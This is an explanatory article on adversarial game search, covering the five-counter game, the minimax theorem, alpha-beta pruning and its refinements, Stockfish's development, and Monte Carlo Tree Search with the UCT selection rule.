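# Planning against an opponent: minimax and Monte Carlo Tree Search

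## What does it mean to plan against an opponent?

Planning against an opponent means choosing actions whose results depend on how someone else responds. The problem is studied in game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, and in artificial intelligence, where board games have been the main testing ground since the 1950s. Board games have exact rules and a clear outcome, but the best move can be extremely hard to find.

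The two dominant methods are *minimax search* and *Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Minimax search looks ahead through moves and replies, assuming that each side picks whatever is best for itself and worst for the other. Monte Carlo Tree Search, which appeared in 2006, examines a sample of the possible continuations. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces both. Alan Turing proposed a form of minimax search for chess in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, which combined Monte Carlo Tree Search with neural networks, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. The ideas behind these methods are older than either, and a game with five counters is enough to introduce most of them.

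### Moves and replies

Two players start with five counters on a table and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Donkers (2003) uses this game in *Searching with Opponent Models*, with matches instead of counters, and calls it nim-5.

Suppose first that the planner plays against a clockwork device that removes exactly one counter after each of the planner's turns. The planner only needs to forecast the rest of the game, which is easy, and all three first moves lead to a win. Now suppose the device instead picks at random among the legal numbers of counters to remove, with equal chances. The planner should then choose the move with the best average result. In both cases, the device's moves don't depend on what the planner is trying to achieve, unlike those of a person who also wants the last counter.

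| First move | Counters left | Clockwork device | Random device | Person who wants to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 4 | win | certain win | win |
| Take two | 3 | win | win with chance 2/3 | loss |
| Take three | 2 | win | win with chance 1/2 | loss |

Taking two is a decent gamble against the random device, which clears the table only one time in three. Against the person it always loses, because the person will take the remaining three every time. Averaging over the possible replies is the wrong way to evaluate a move when the opponent chooses replies to make the planner lose.

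### Solving the game from the end

A *game tree* is a diagram of all move sequences from a position, with a payoff at each end. One move by one player is a *ply*, so the sequence "take one, take three, take one" is three plies long. Donkers lists 28 sequences for the five-counter game, including the empty one at the start, and 13 of them are complete games. The first player takes the last counter in seven of those and the second player in six. The other 15 sequences are unfinished games, with 27 legal moves available in total, so the *branching factor*, the average number of legal moves in a position, is 27/15, or 1.8. Forgó (2004) points out in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that chess begins with 20 legal moves and 20 replies to each, so its tree has 421 positions after one ply by each side.

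If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. This makes the game a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Two firms that could both earn more if each produced less are not in a zero-sum game. The game is also one of *perfect information*, because both players see everything that has happened so far. Poker is not, because players have hidden cards.

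The game can be solved by working backward from the end. If one, two or three counters remain, the player to move takes them all and wins. If four remain, the player to move loses, because any move leaves one, two or three counters for the other player to take. With five counters, the first player therefore wins by taking one, which leaves four, and then taking everything left on the next turn.

We can apply this reasoning to the tree by copying values upwards. A position where the first player moves gets the highest value among the positions one move later, and a position where the second player moves gets the lowest. The result is its *minimax value*, the payoff when both sides play perfectly in a zero-sum game. The starting position has the value 1 for the first player, and the position after a first move of two has the value −1.

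A *strategy* is a full plan for what to do in every situation a player could face, even those that the plan's own earlier choices rule out. By this definition, each player in the five-counter game has 36 strategies. Only two of the first player's strategies force a win. Neither opens with two, and they differ only in what the player would do after that opening.

### What Zermelo proved

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo asked whether every game of this sort has such a solution, using chess as his example. In its modern form, his theorem states that either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extend the statement to all two-player games with complete information, alternating moves and a finite number of stages. The five-counter game has no draws, so one of the players must be able to force a win.

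Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that he did not use the backward reasoning above, though textbooks often credit him with it. For each position, he defined the set of continuations by which White can win within a given number of moves however Black plays. White can force a win exactly when this set is not empty for some number of moves. He defined a similar set of continuations by which White can avoid defeat forever. If that set is empty, Black can force a win.

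Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a forced win takes. He claimed that if White can force a win, White can do it in no more moves than the game has positions. A longer win would repeat some position, he argued, and White could have played the first time what White played the second time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, which is that Black need not reply the same way both times. László Kalmár filled the gap a year or so after König's paper, so the claim holds.

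Zermelo wrote at the outset that his considerations "do not deal with any method of practical play". He showed that a best result exists for every position, but left open which result belongs to the starting position of chess. He added that if somebody settled that exactly, chess would stop being a game. Working backwards takes a minute with five counters, but it requires reaching the ends of the game tree, and the tree for chess or Go is far too large.

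Programs for large games therefore stop searching before the end of the game and use an *evaluation function* to estimate how good the position is. Donkers gives one for the five-counter game. The search looks two plies ahead and, if counters remain, scores the position for the first player as 1/(6 − *n*), where *n* is the number of counters already gone. If the first player takes one, the possible replies lead to scores of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the second player would choose the reply that leads to 1/4. If the first player takes two or three, the second player can end the game at once, for a score of −1. The best worst case is 1/4, so the shortened search also picks taking one. This is encouraging because the search never reached a win for the first player, but such a small game is a weak test.

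### When both players move at once

The first player in the five-counter game could announce the whole plan in advance and still win, but a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses to an opponent who plays paper. There, both players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and equal choices draw.

The scoring is the same as before, with 0 for a draw. Every throw loses to some other throw, so the first player can guarantee only −1 with a fixed throw. If the second player fixes a throw instead, the first player can score 1. Solving the five-counter game backward gave it a single value, but here fixed throws leave a gap between −1 and 1, and neither number is a sensible estimate of what the game is worth.

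The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses moves at random with set probabilities. Suppose the first player throws rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Against rock, this wins, loses and draws equally often, for an average of 0, and the same is true against paper and scissors. The second player can use the same strategy, so neither player can force the average away from 0.

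John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works for two players with opposed interests and finitely many strategies. Write $g(p,q)$ for the first player's payoff when the players use strategies $p$ and $q$, and let them choose these with probabilities $x_p$ and $y_q$. The average payoff is

$$h(x,y)=\sum_p\sum_q g(p,q)\,x_p\,y_q ,$$

and the *minimax theorem* states that

$$\max_x \min_y h(x,y)=\min_y \max_x h(x,y).$$

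The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest limit the second player can put on that payoff. The left can never exceed the right, but proving that they are equal is harder. According to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), von Neumann did it by proving that a "saddle point" exists, a pair of mixed strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

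The theorem applies to much more than simultaneous throws because von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan. Two chess players could each choose a plan before touching a piece, and the two plans would determine every move. Any finite game can in principle become one simultaneous choice between plans. For the five-counter game, this gives a table of 36 rows and 36 columns. Two of the rows contain only wins for the first player, so neither player needs to randomise.

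A saddle point is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two players are in a Nash equilibrium if both throw rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) extended the idea to games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed.

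### A guarantee and a best response

A planner might want a strategy with a high *guarantee*, which is the payoff it secures whatever the opponent does, or a *best response*, which is the strategy that earns most against one particular opponent strategy. Forgó's example of a penalty kick in football shows how much the two can differ. The kicker shoots right, middle or left while the keeper dives right, stays in the middle or dives left. The payoffs are goals from ten kicks, and Forgó made up plausible numbers for them.

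| | Keeper right | Keeper middle | Keeper left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots left, or always right, is guaranteed an average of 5 goals from ten kicks, and one who always shoots down the middle is guaranteed only 3. A kicker who mixes, shooting left and right with probability about 0.416 each and down the middle otherwise, averages about 7.17 goals wherever the keeper goes. No strategy guarantees more, so this is the value of the game.

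Suppose, though, that this keeper always dives right. Shooting left is the best response and scores 9, while the safe mixture still scores 7.17, almost two goals fewer. But if the keeper notices that every shot goes left and starts diving left, the score drops to 5. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its score falls below the game's value when the opponent plays the best response to it. For always shooting left, it is 7.17 − 5, or 2.17 goals. The safe mixture has an exploitability of zero.

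Kjeldsen reports the complaint that von Neumann's solution is too defensive, because it is the best one can do in the worst case. The complaint is stronger in the five-counter game, where all 36 of the second player's strategies have the same worst case, a loss. Minimax therefore gives the second player no reason to prefer any of them, although some would surely win more often than others against a fallible first player. To choose among them, the second player has to know something about the first.

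### What the planner may not know

The first thing a planner may not know is what the opponent wants. Minimax assumes that the opponent's aims are directly opposed to the planner's. This can be wrong: a parent playing counters with a child may prefer to lose, and two drivers meeting on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash. A minimax guarantee still holds in such cases because it covers every possible reply, but the planner may miss a much better result that the other side would gladly have allowed.

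An opponent's *ability* is separate from its aims, because an opponent can want to win and fail to see how. The usual summary of playing strength is the *Elo rating*, a scale on which a difference in points predicts the expected score. In the standard formula, a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% against the weaker one, counting draws as half. To predict which mistakes the weaker player makes, the planner needs an *opponent model*, a description of how the opponent chooses moves, such as "throws rock half the time". Donkers notes that Deep Blue's team worked with grandmasters who studied Kasparov's games and supplied the program with knowledge of his style. Often the planner cannot settle on one model and has to weigh several *opponent types*, which are possible opponents with different aims or skill. For example, a planner might think it equally likely that the other player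 always throws rock or throws at random. Paper is then the best throw, because it beats the first type and breaks even on average against the second. It may not be the best throw if the opponent is a type the planner didn't consider.

Planning also depends on what each player knows. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors writes down a throw and hides the paper before the other chooses. The second player could be in any of three positions but cannot tell which. These positions form an *information set*, the positions a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. In the five-counter game, every information set contains a single position, so a player can plan for each position separately. In poker, a bet may come from a strong hand or a bluff, and a planner cannot carry out a plan with a different best reply to each hand, because it does not know which hand it is facing.

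## How does minimax search choose a move?

Minimax search looks ahead through part of the game tree, estimates the value of the positions where it stops, and copies those values back up to the current position. As in the five-counter game, it takes the highest value where the planner moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. Programmers write this as a function that calls itself, with a depth that falls by one at each ply:

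```
minimax(position, depth):
    if the game is over: return the payoff
    if depth = 0: return evaluate(position)
    if the planner is to move:
        return the highest minimax(next, depth − 1) over all next positions
    else:
        return the lowest minimax(next, depth − 1) over all next positions
```

The program calls this function on the position after each of its legal moves and plays the move with the highest value. Only the call to `evaluate` involves guessing. Without that call, the search would have to reach the end of every possible game.

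### Stopping at a fixed depth

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a computer cannot feasibly choose a move by calculating every variation to the end of the game. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities after one move by each side and roughly 10<sup>120</sup> over a 40-move game. A machine that calculated one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

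He proposed looking a set number of moves ahead, evaluating every position at that depth, and working back by taking maxima and minima. He called this a type A strategy. It needs an evaluation function, and he gave one as an illustration:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B+\Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D+\Delta S+\Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M counts legal moves. If White is a knight ahead and has two more doubled pawns and five more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

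An exact evaluation of a chess position would need only three values: win, draw and loss. Shannon wanted a continuous scale because real players make mistakes, so a position with an extra queen is much easier to win than one with an extra pawn. That difference would not matter between perfect players, who he imagined would look at the board for a moment and then either agree to a draw or have one of them resign.

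Shannon expected a type A program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. He also noticed that the program would always play the same move in the same position, so an opponent who beat it once could win again by repeating the game. He suggested choosing at random among moves of nearly equal value.

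### A worked example

The planner has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The search stops after the replies and evaluates the nine resulting positions from the planner's point of view.

| Planner's move | Values after the three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

The planner plays A, which is worth 3. C can lead to 14, the highest value in the tree, but an opponent trying to minimize the planner's value will answer C with the reply worth 2.

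The search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as the planner does and picks the reply with the lowest value. If the opponent evaluates positions differently and picks another reply to A, the planner gets 8 or 12 instead of 3. An exact minimax value of 3 would guarantee an outcome of at least 3, but these values are estimates, so the planner is only sure of reaching a position that its evaluation function scores at 3 or more.

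### Alpha-beta pruning

The program can find the same move without looking at all nine values. It works from left to right and finds that A is worth 3. The first reply to B is worth 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less, whatever the other two replies are worth. Since A is worth more, the program can drop B without looking at the 4 and the 6.

The program has to examine all three replies to move C. The first two are worth 14 and 5, both better than 3, so they don't rule C out. The third is worth 2, which does. In total, the program has examined seven positions and skipped two.

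In deeper trees the program has to carry two numbers down with it. *Alpha* is the highest value the planner can already secure by an earlier choice, and *beta* is the lowest value to which the opponent can already hold the planner. If alpha reaches or passes beta in some position, one of the players has a better or equal option earlier on and has no reason to enter that position, so the search can leave it:

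```
alphabeta(position, depth, alpha, beta):
    if the game is over: return the payoff
    if depth = 0: return evaluate(position)
    if the planner is to move:
        value = −infinity
        for each next position:
            value = max(value, alphabeta(next, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
            alpha = max(alpha, value)
            if alpha ≥ beta: stop the loop
    else:
        value = +infinity
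        for each next position:
            value = min(value, alphabeta(next, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
            beta = min(beta, value)
            if alpha ≥ beta: stop the loop
    return value
```

The first call uses minus infinity for alpha and plus infinity for beta. After move A, alpha is 3. The first reply to B lowers beta to 2, which is below alpha, so the loop stops. Programmers call this a *cutoff*.

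Several researchers invented alpha-beta independently from the 1950s on, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess programmers. Alpha-beta returns the same value as plain minimax for the position where the search starts, if both search to the same depth.

### How much pruning saves

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. In a tree with *b* moves in every position and a depth of *d* plies, alpha-beta must examine at least

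$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

positions at the bottom of the tree, its *leaves*. The brackets round *d*/2 up and down.

The formula counts the leaves the search needs to prove that the position is worth *v*. To show that the planner can get at least *v*, the search needs one good move at each of the planner's turns but must check every reply by the opponent. The opponent moves on half of the plies, rounded down, which gives the second term. To show that the opponent can hold the planner to at most *v*, the search must check every planner move but only one reply to each, which gives the first term. Both counts include the leaf reached when both sides play their best, so the formula subtracts 1.

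For the nine-leaf tree, the minimum is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 leaves. The search above examined seven because the 2 came last among the replies to C. If it had come first, the program would have skipped the 14 and the 5.

Chess has about 35 moves per position. At a depth of 8 plies, plain minimax examines 35<sup>8</sup> leaves, about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta examines 2 × 35<sup>4</sup> − 1 leaves, or 3,001,249, about 750,000 times fewer. Plain minimax could not complete a fifth ply with that many leaves.

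In the best case, going from 7 plies to 8 roughly doubles the number of leaves alpha-beta evaluates, while going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by 18. In the worst case, where the search always tries the best move last, alpha-beta skips nothing.

### Getting close to the best case

*Move ordering* means guessing which moves are likely to be best and searching those first, such as captures or moves that caused a cutoff in similar positions. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how often the first move tried caused the cutoff, in positions where one occurred. They tested three tournament programs, Chinook for checkers, Keyano for Othello and Phoenix for chess. In positions that the programs had searched deeply, the figure was over 90 to 95%. Close to the leaves it was roughly 90%, and 75% for Keyano. Most positions in a tree are close to the leaves,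 so better move ordering could still help.

*Iterative deepening* lets a program choose a move under a time limit. The program searches 1 ply deep, then 2, then 3, and when time runs out it plays the best move from the last search it finished. If it started with an 8-ply search and ran out of time halfway, it might not have looked at the best move yet. The shallower searches together take less work than the deepest one. With 35 moves per position and perfect ordering, the searches to depths 1 through 7 examine about 1.7 million leaves in total, compared with 3 million for depth 8 alone. Each search also provides a best move for the next one to try first, which improves the ordering.

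The same position can also turn up many times in one search. White can advance the king's pawn and then the queen's pawn, or the other way round, and reach the same position. A *transposition table* stores the values and best moves of positions already searched, so that the program doesn't search them again. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising repeated positions reduced the smallest possible chess tree by a factor of about 4 at a depth of 9 plies. In checkers the factor was 9 at a depth of 15. The gain was smaller in Othello, where a single move can change many squares and playing moves in a different order rarely leads to the same position.

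With all these methods in place, programs came close to the theoretical minimum. Researchers had reported that the chess program Belle was within a factor of 2.2 of it, and Zugzwang within 1.2. Plaat and colleagues thought these figures too flattering, partly because programs do much better at odd depths than at even ones. They also pointed out that the true minimum can be lower than the usual one, because a program stops at the first move that causes a cutoff, although another move might do so with much less work. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few legal replies and so produces a small tree, but the program won't search those checks if a quiet move with a large tree has already caused a cutoff. They could not compute the true minimum, which would have meant comparing an enormous number of possible trees, but they estimated that it was well below the usual figure.

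### Positions that are not ready for evaluation

If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, Shannon's function counts White as nine points ahead. That score is badly wrong if the search stops there. Shannon thought that adding terms to the formula would not help much, and he suggested continuing the search until the position settles down. He sketched a test for unsettled positions, such as those in which a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one. The search would go at least two moves deep and continue as long as the position was unsettled, up to perhaps ten moves.

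Programs now do this with *quiescence search*. When the normal search ends, they keep examining captures, and sometimes checks, until none are worth making, and then evaluate the position. The player to move may also decline to capture and accept the evaluation of the current position, since players aren't obliged to make bad captures.

Shannon also wanted the program to choose which lines to explore, and he called a program with both improvements type B. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud about a position. One master considered only 16 variations and 44 positions in total. But a program that explores selectively may discard a move that only looks bad, such as a sacrifice. Plaat describes trying all moves as essential to minimax because a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack.

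Chess programs use *late move reductions*. They search the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply, then search a later move again to full depth if it does better than expected. Unlike alpha-beta, this can change the answer, because a shallow search may miss what is good about a move. Programmers accept that risk because the time saved lets the program look further ahead along the important lines.

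A program can also search without a fixed depth. *Unbounded minimax* repeatedly follows the line that currently looks best for both sides, adds the positions one ply beyond its end, evaluates them, and updates the values back to the start. The line that looks best may change after each update, so the program searches some lines deeper than others. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) reports that Athénan, a program built on this method, has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad, the main international competition for programs that play board games.

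### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a limited depth can score a delayed loss as if it had been avoided. Suppose the program's bishop is trapped, and the opponent needs one quiet move to attack it and another to capture it. A 4-ply search reaches the capture on the last ply and scores the line −3. But if the program first pushes a pawn to attack a rook, the opponent takes the pawn on ply 2 and attacks the bishop only on ply 4, so the capture moves to ply 6, beyond the search. This line scores −1 for the lost pawn, so the program plays it. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up another pawn for the same reason.

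This is the *horizon effect*. Quiescence search doesn't fix it here because the main search ends with the program to move, and the program can decline any captures and count the bishop as safe. Searching 6 plies would reveal the loss here, but a longer series of delaying moves can hide it again. Many programs therefore search forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply than others, so that delaying moves use up less of the search depth.

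### When looking deeper makes things worse

Programs that search deeper generally play better, but Dana Nau (1983) described a large class of game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions consistently worse for a wide range of evaluation functions. He called such trees *pathological*. For a long time, almost everybody had assumed that deeper search would help in any game. Nau and Don Beal had published the first results in 1979 and 1980, which, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), came out of attempts to explain why minimax works so well.

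In a small example, the planner has a good move and a bad move, and the opponent has two replies to each. Both replies to the good move leave the planner in a won position, while one reply to the bad move leaves it in a won position and the other in a lost one. The evaluation function returns only "win" or "loss", and it is wrong at random about one position in ten.

If the program evaluates the positions right after its own move, it picks the good move 90% of the time, counting ties as a coin flip. If it looks one ply further, it has to evaluate both replies correctly to recognise the good move as a win, which happens only 81% of the time. It also mistakes the bad move for a win 9% of the time. Overall, the extra ply reduces how often it picks the good move to 86%, because an error in evaluating either reply can make the minimum wrong.

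Real evaluation functions usually become more accurate as the game goes on, which is one reason real games mostly avoid the pathology. In the example, if the error rate fell from 10% to 5% one ply deeper, the program would pick the good move 93% of the time, so the extra ply would help. It helps whenever the deeper error rate is below about 7%. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, concluded that a falling error rate is enough by itself to remove the pathology.

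The more common explanation is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. Two chess positions that differ by one reply have almost all their pieces on the same squares, so an evaluation function tends to be right about both or wrong about both. If its errors after the good move always coincided, the program would miss that move 10% of the time instead of 19%. Nau's trees lacked this resemblance. The number of moves and the number of different values the evaluation can return also play a part. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) studied these two factors together with similarity in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, because earlier work had studied each factor separately. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) took up the still-open question of which combinations matter most.

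Both explanations can be true, and a designer can check for each. In an unfamiliar setting, more search may not help if the planner's estimates are no better for later positions than for earlier ones.

### Games with dice

Chess moves involve no chance, but in backgammon each player rolls dice before moving, so the game tree needs *chance nodes*, points where neither player chooses. The search gives each chance node the average of the values one step later, weighted by their probabilities, and still takes maxima and minima at the other nodes.

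Suppose that in the nine-leaf tree, a fair coin decides after move C whether the opponent may use the reply worth 2. The opponent's best available reply is then worth 2 half of the time and 5 the other half, so move C is worth (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and the planner should prefer it to A.

Ordinary minimax needs only the correct order of the values, because maxima and minima do not depend on how far apart the numbers are. With the coin in the game, the search averages values, so the distances matter too. If the evaluation function returned 0 where it now returns 2, the order of the nine values would be the same, but C would be worth 2.5 and A would be the best move again. Chance nodes also widen the tree. Two dice can land in 21 different ways, and the search has to consider all of them at every turn.

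### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

IBM's Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function built for chess, and it ran on special-purpose chips that examined on the order of 100 million positions per second. It beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in New York in 1997. Its design descended from Shannon's, but it was much faster and its evaluation function contained far more chess knowledge.

Stockfish, which volunteers have developed since 2008, is a free program and the strongest chess program today. It also uses alpha-beta, and it often searches unpromising moves to a reduced depth. For its first twelve years, it evaluated positions using rules that people had written and tuned. Neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, became strong enough to replace those rules. AlphaZero, a program with a large neural network, beat Stockfish in a match announced in 2017.

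Large neural networks are too slow for a search that evaluates many millions of positions. In 2018, Yu Nasu addressed this problem for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, with a design called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). The network's inputs describe which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can update the output of the first and largest layer instead of recalculating it. The rest of the network is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

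In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added such a network to their alpha-beta search. The next release, version 12, won ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the programs swapping colours. In version 16.1 the developers removed the last of the handwritten evaluation and added a second, smaller network to save time on easy positions.

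Stockfish 18 gave the network information about which pieces are under threat. It also let the search correct the evaluation using patterns it finds along the way. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 examines more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. Version 19, the current one, came out in September 2026. The developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which means an expected score of about 56% against it. They also dropped the second network because it had weakened play in some positions.

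The developers' own tests compare Stockfish only with its earlier versions, but it also wins tournaments against other engines. In the Top Chess Engine Championship season that ran from January to April 2026, a development version of Stockfish played a newcomer called Reckless in a final of 100 games. Stockfish won 41, drew 36 and lost 23, for a score of 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. The score implies a lead of about 63 Elo points over Reckless.

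## How does Monte Carlo Tree Search choose a move?

Monte Carlo Tree Search estimates how good a move is by simulating many games that begin with it and averaging their results. It gives more simulations to the moves that have done well so far, so its game tree grows deeper along those moves than along others. The method needs no evaluation function, which made it attractive for Go, where nobody had managed to write a good one.

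### Why alpha-beta failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. A position has about 200 legal moves, compared with 37 in chess, and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57 (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*). With 200 moves per position and perfect move ordering, an 8-ply alpha-beta search examines 3.2 billion leaves, about a thousand times as many as in chess.

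The size of the tree can't fully explain why chess methods fail at Go, though. On a 9 by 9 board, Go has fewer possible positions than chess and a similar number of moves available in each. Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the methods of chess programming still failed to beat experienced players on this smaller board.

The bigger problem in Go was evaluating positions. Counting pieces gives a useful estimate in chess, but counting territory in Go is less reliable because a player who is behind often has a stronger strategic position that compensates, and a stone can affect a fight hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation functions for Go judged positions about as well as a beginner. Quiescence search did not help either, because most Go positions remain unsettled even when neither side can capture anything.

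Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have a separate dan scale above that. After three decades of work, the strongest classical programs had reached about 6 kyu on a popular Go server.

### Judging a position by random games

If a program cannot evaluate an unfinished position, it can estimate the position's value with *playouts*, which are simulated continuations of the game. In the simplest version, both sides play random legal moves until the game ends. The program runs many playouts after each of its legal moves and compares the average results.

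This works in the game with five counters. In the table, a win for the first player scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and both sides remove counters at random after the first move.

| First move | Average of random playouts | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | 2/3 | 1 |
| Take two | 1/2 | 0 |
| Take three | 1/2 | 0 |

The playouts favour the right move, but they give taking two a winning chance of 1/2, although it always loses to a competent opponent. More playouts would make this estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 0. Coulom calculates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that estimating a winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts per move.

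Playouts use random moves so that the simulated player's mistakes vary from game to game. Gelly and colleagues give the example of a player that finds the best move in 90% of positions and always errs in the other 10%. Without randomness, every playout from a position is the same game, so one mistake in it spoils the estimate each time. Randomness also helps distinguish positions that are easy to win from those where only one precise line wins, which is useful against opponents who make mistakes. Most Go programs settled on playouts that choose at random among sensible-looking moves. Stronger playouts did not always make a stronger program, because they were slower and sometimes too predictable.

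### The four phases

Two papers in 2006 turned playouts into a search method. Coulom's program Crazy Stone stored the first part of each simulated game in a tree and used the results to steer later simulations. Earlier Go programs built similar trees but deleted the moves that looked worst, so a few unlucky playouts could eliminate a good move. Crazy Stone kept every move and sampled the worse-looking ones less often. Independently, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) supplied the rule that most later programs adopted for dividing simulations among moves.

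Each simulation has four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing at each position by a rule that weighs past results against uncertainty.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position with an untried move, it plays that move and adds the new position to the tree.
3. *Playout.* From there, both sides play random or simple moves to the end of the game.
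4. *Backup.* The program adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.

```
repeat until time runs out:
    node = current position
    while the game is not over and every move at node has been tried:
        node = the child with the highest selection score
    if the game is not over:
        node = a new child, reached by an untried move
    result = outcome of a playout from node
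    for each node on the path back to the start:
        visits = visits + 1
        total  = total + result for the player who moved into this node
play the first move with the most visits
```

The second-to-last line contains the sign change. If a win is 1 and a loss is −1, a result recorded as 1 for the planner's moves is recorded as −1 for the opponent's. If results range from 0 to 1, the program records 1 minus the result for the opponent's moves instead. Each player can then pick the highest score among their own moves. Some programs keep all averages from one player's point of view and have the other player pick the lowest score, which is equivalent.

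Suppose the program plays the five-counter game and has tried each first move once. The playouts after taking one and taking two were wins, and the playout after taking three was a loss. The first two moves are tied, and the program happens to choose taking two, which leaves three counters. It then adds a reply to the tree, say the opponent taking all three. This ends the game, so the program records a loss without a playout. After the backup, taking two has one win from two visits, and the opponent's reply has one win from one visit. The next simulation starts with taking one. When the program returns to taking two, it will first try the opponent's other replies and then favour taking all three, which wins at once for the opponent.

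### Which move to try next

The selection rule has to solve the same problem as a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while trying them all equally wastes money on bad ones. The loss compared with always playing the best machine is called *regret*. For a large class of payouts, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, whatever method the gambler uses.

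A simple rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", comes within a constant factor of this limit. It scores each machine by adding a bonus to its average so far, with a larger bonus for machines that have had fewer plays, and then plays the machine with the highest score. The bonus is large enough that after *t* plays, the chance that a machine's true average lies above its score is at most 1/*t*<sup>4</sup>.

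Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every position in the tree as a gambler's problem of this kind, with moves as the machines. They called the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". The score of a move *a* is

$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}},$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the simulations that chose *a*, *n*(*a*) is the number of those simulations, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *C* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. UCB1 corresponds to *C* = √2, or about 1.414. An untried move goes first.

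With *N* = 100 and *C* = 1.414, three moves might have these records:

| Move | Visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Y | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Z | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The program tries Z next, although Z has the worst average, because that average is still very uncertain after only ten visits. If it stayed at 0.40, the program would try Z twelve times in a row before going back to Y. The choice depends heavily on the constant. With *C* = 0.4, the scores would be 0.71, 0.66 and 0.67, and the program would try X.

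The bonus only guides the simulations. When time runs out, many programs play the move with the most visits, since a high average from a few visits may be luck. The search can stop after any number of simulations, while alpha-beta needs iterative deepening to do the same.

### The opponent inside the search

Minimax assumes that the opponent finds the best reply everywhere within the search depth. Monte Carlo Tree Search makes no such fixed assumption. It chooses the opponent's moves with the same selection rule, the same constant and the same averages, reversed, so a move that has won 60% of its simulations for the planner counts as having won 40% for the opponent.

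The simulated opponent gets better as the search goes on. At a position with three visits, it is still trying replies one after another, but after thousands of visits it nearly always chooses the reply with the best results. In the playouts below the tree, it plays at random or by simple rules. A planner with less thinking time is therefore, in effect, preparing for a weaker opponent. The standard method doesn't model the actual opponent, though some programs add a separate model for this.

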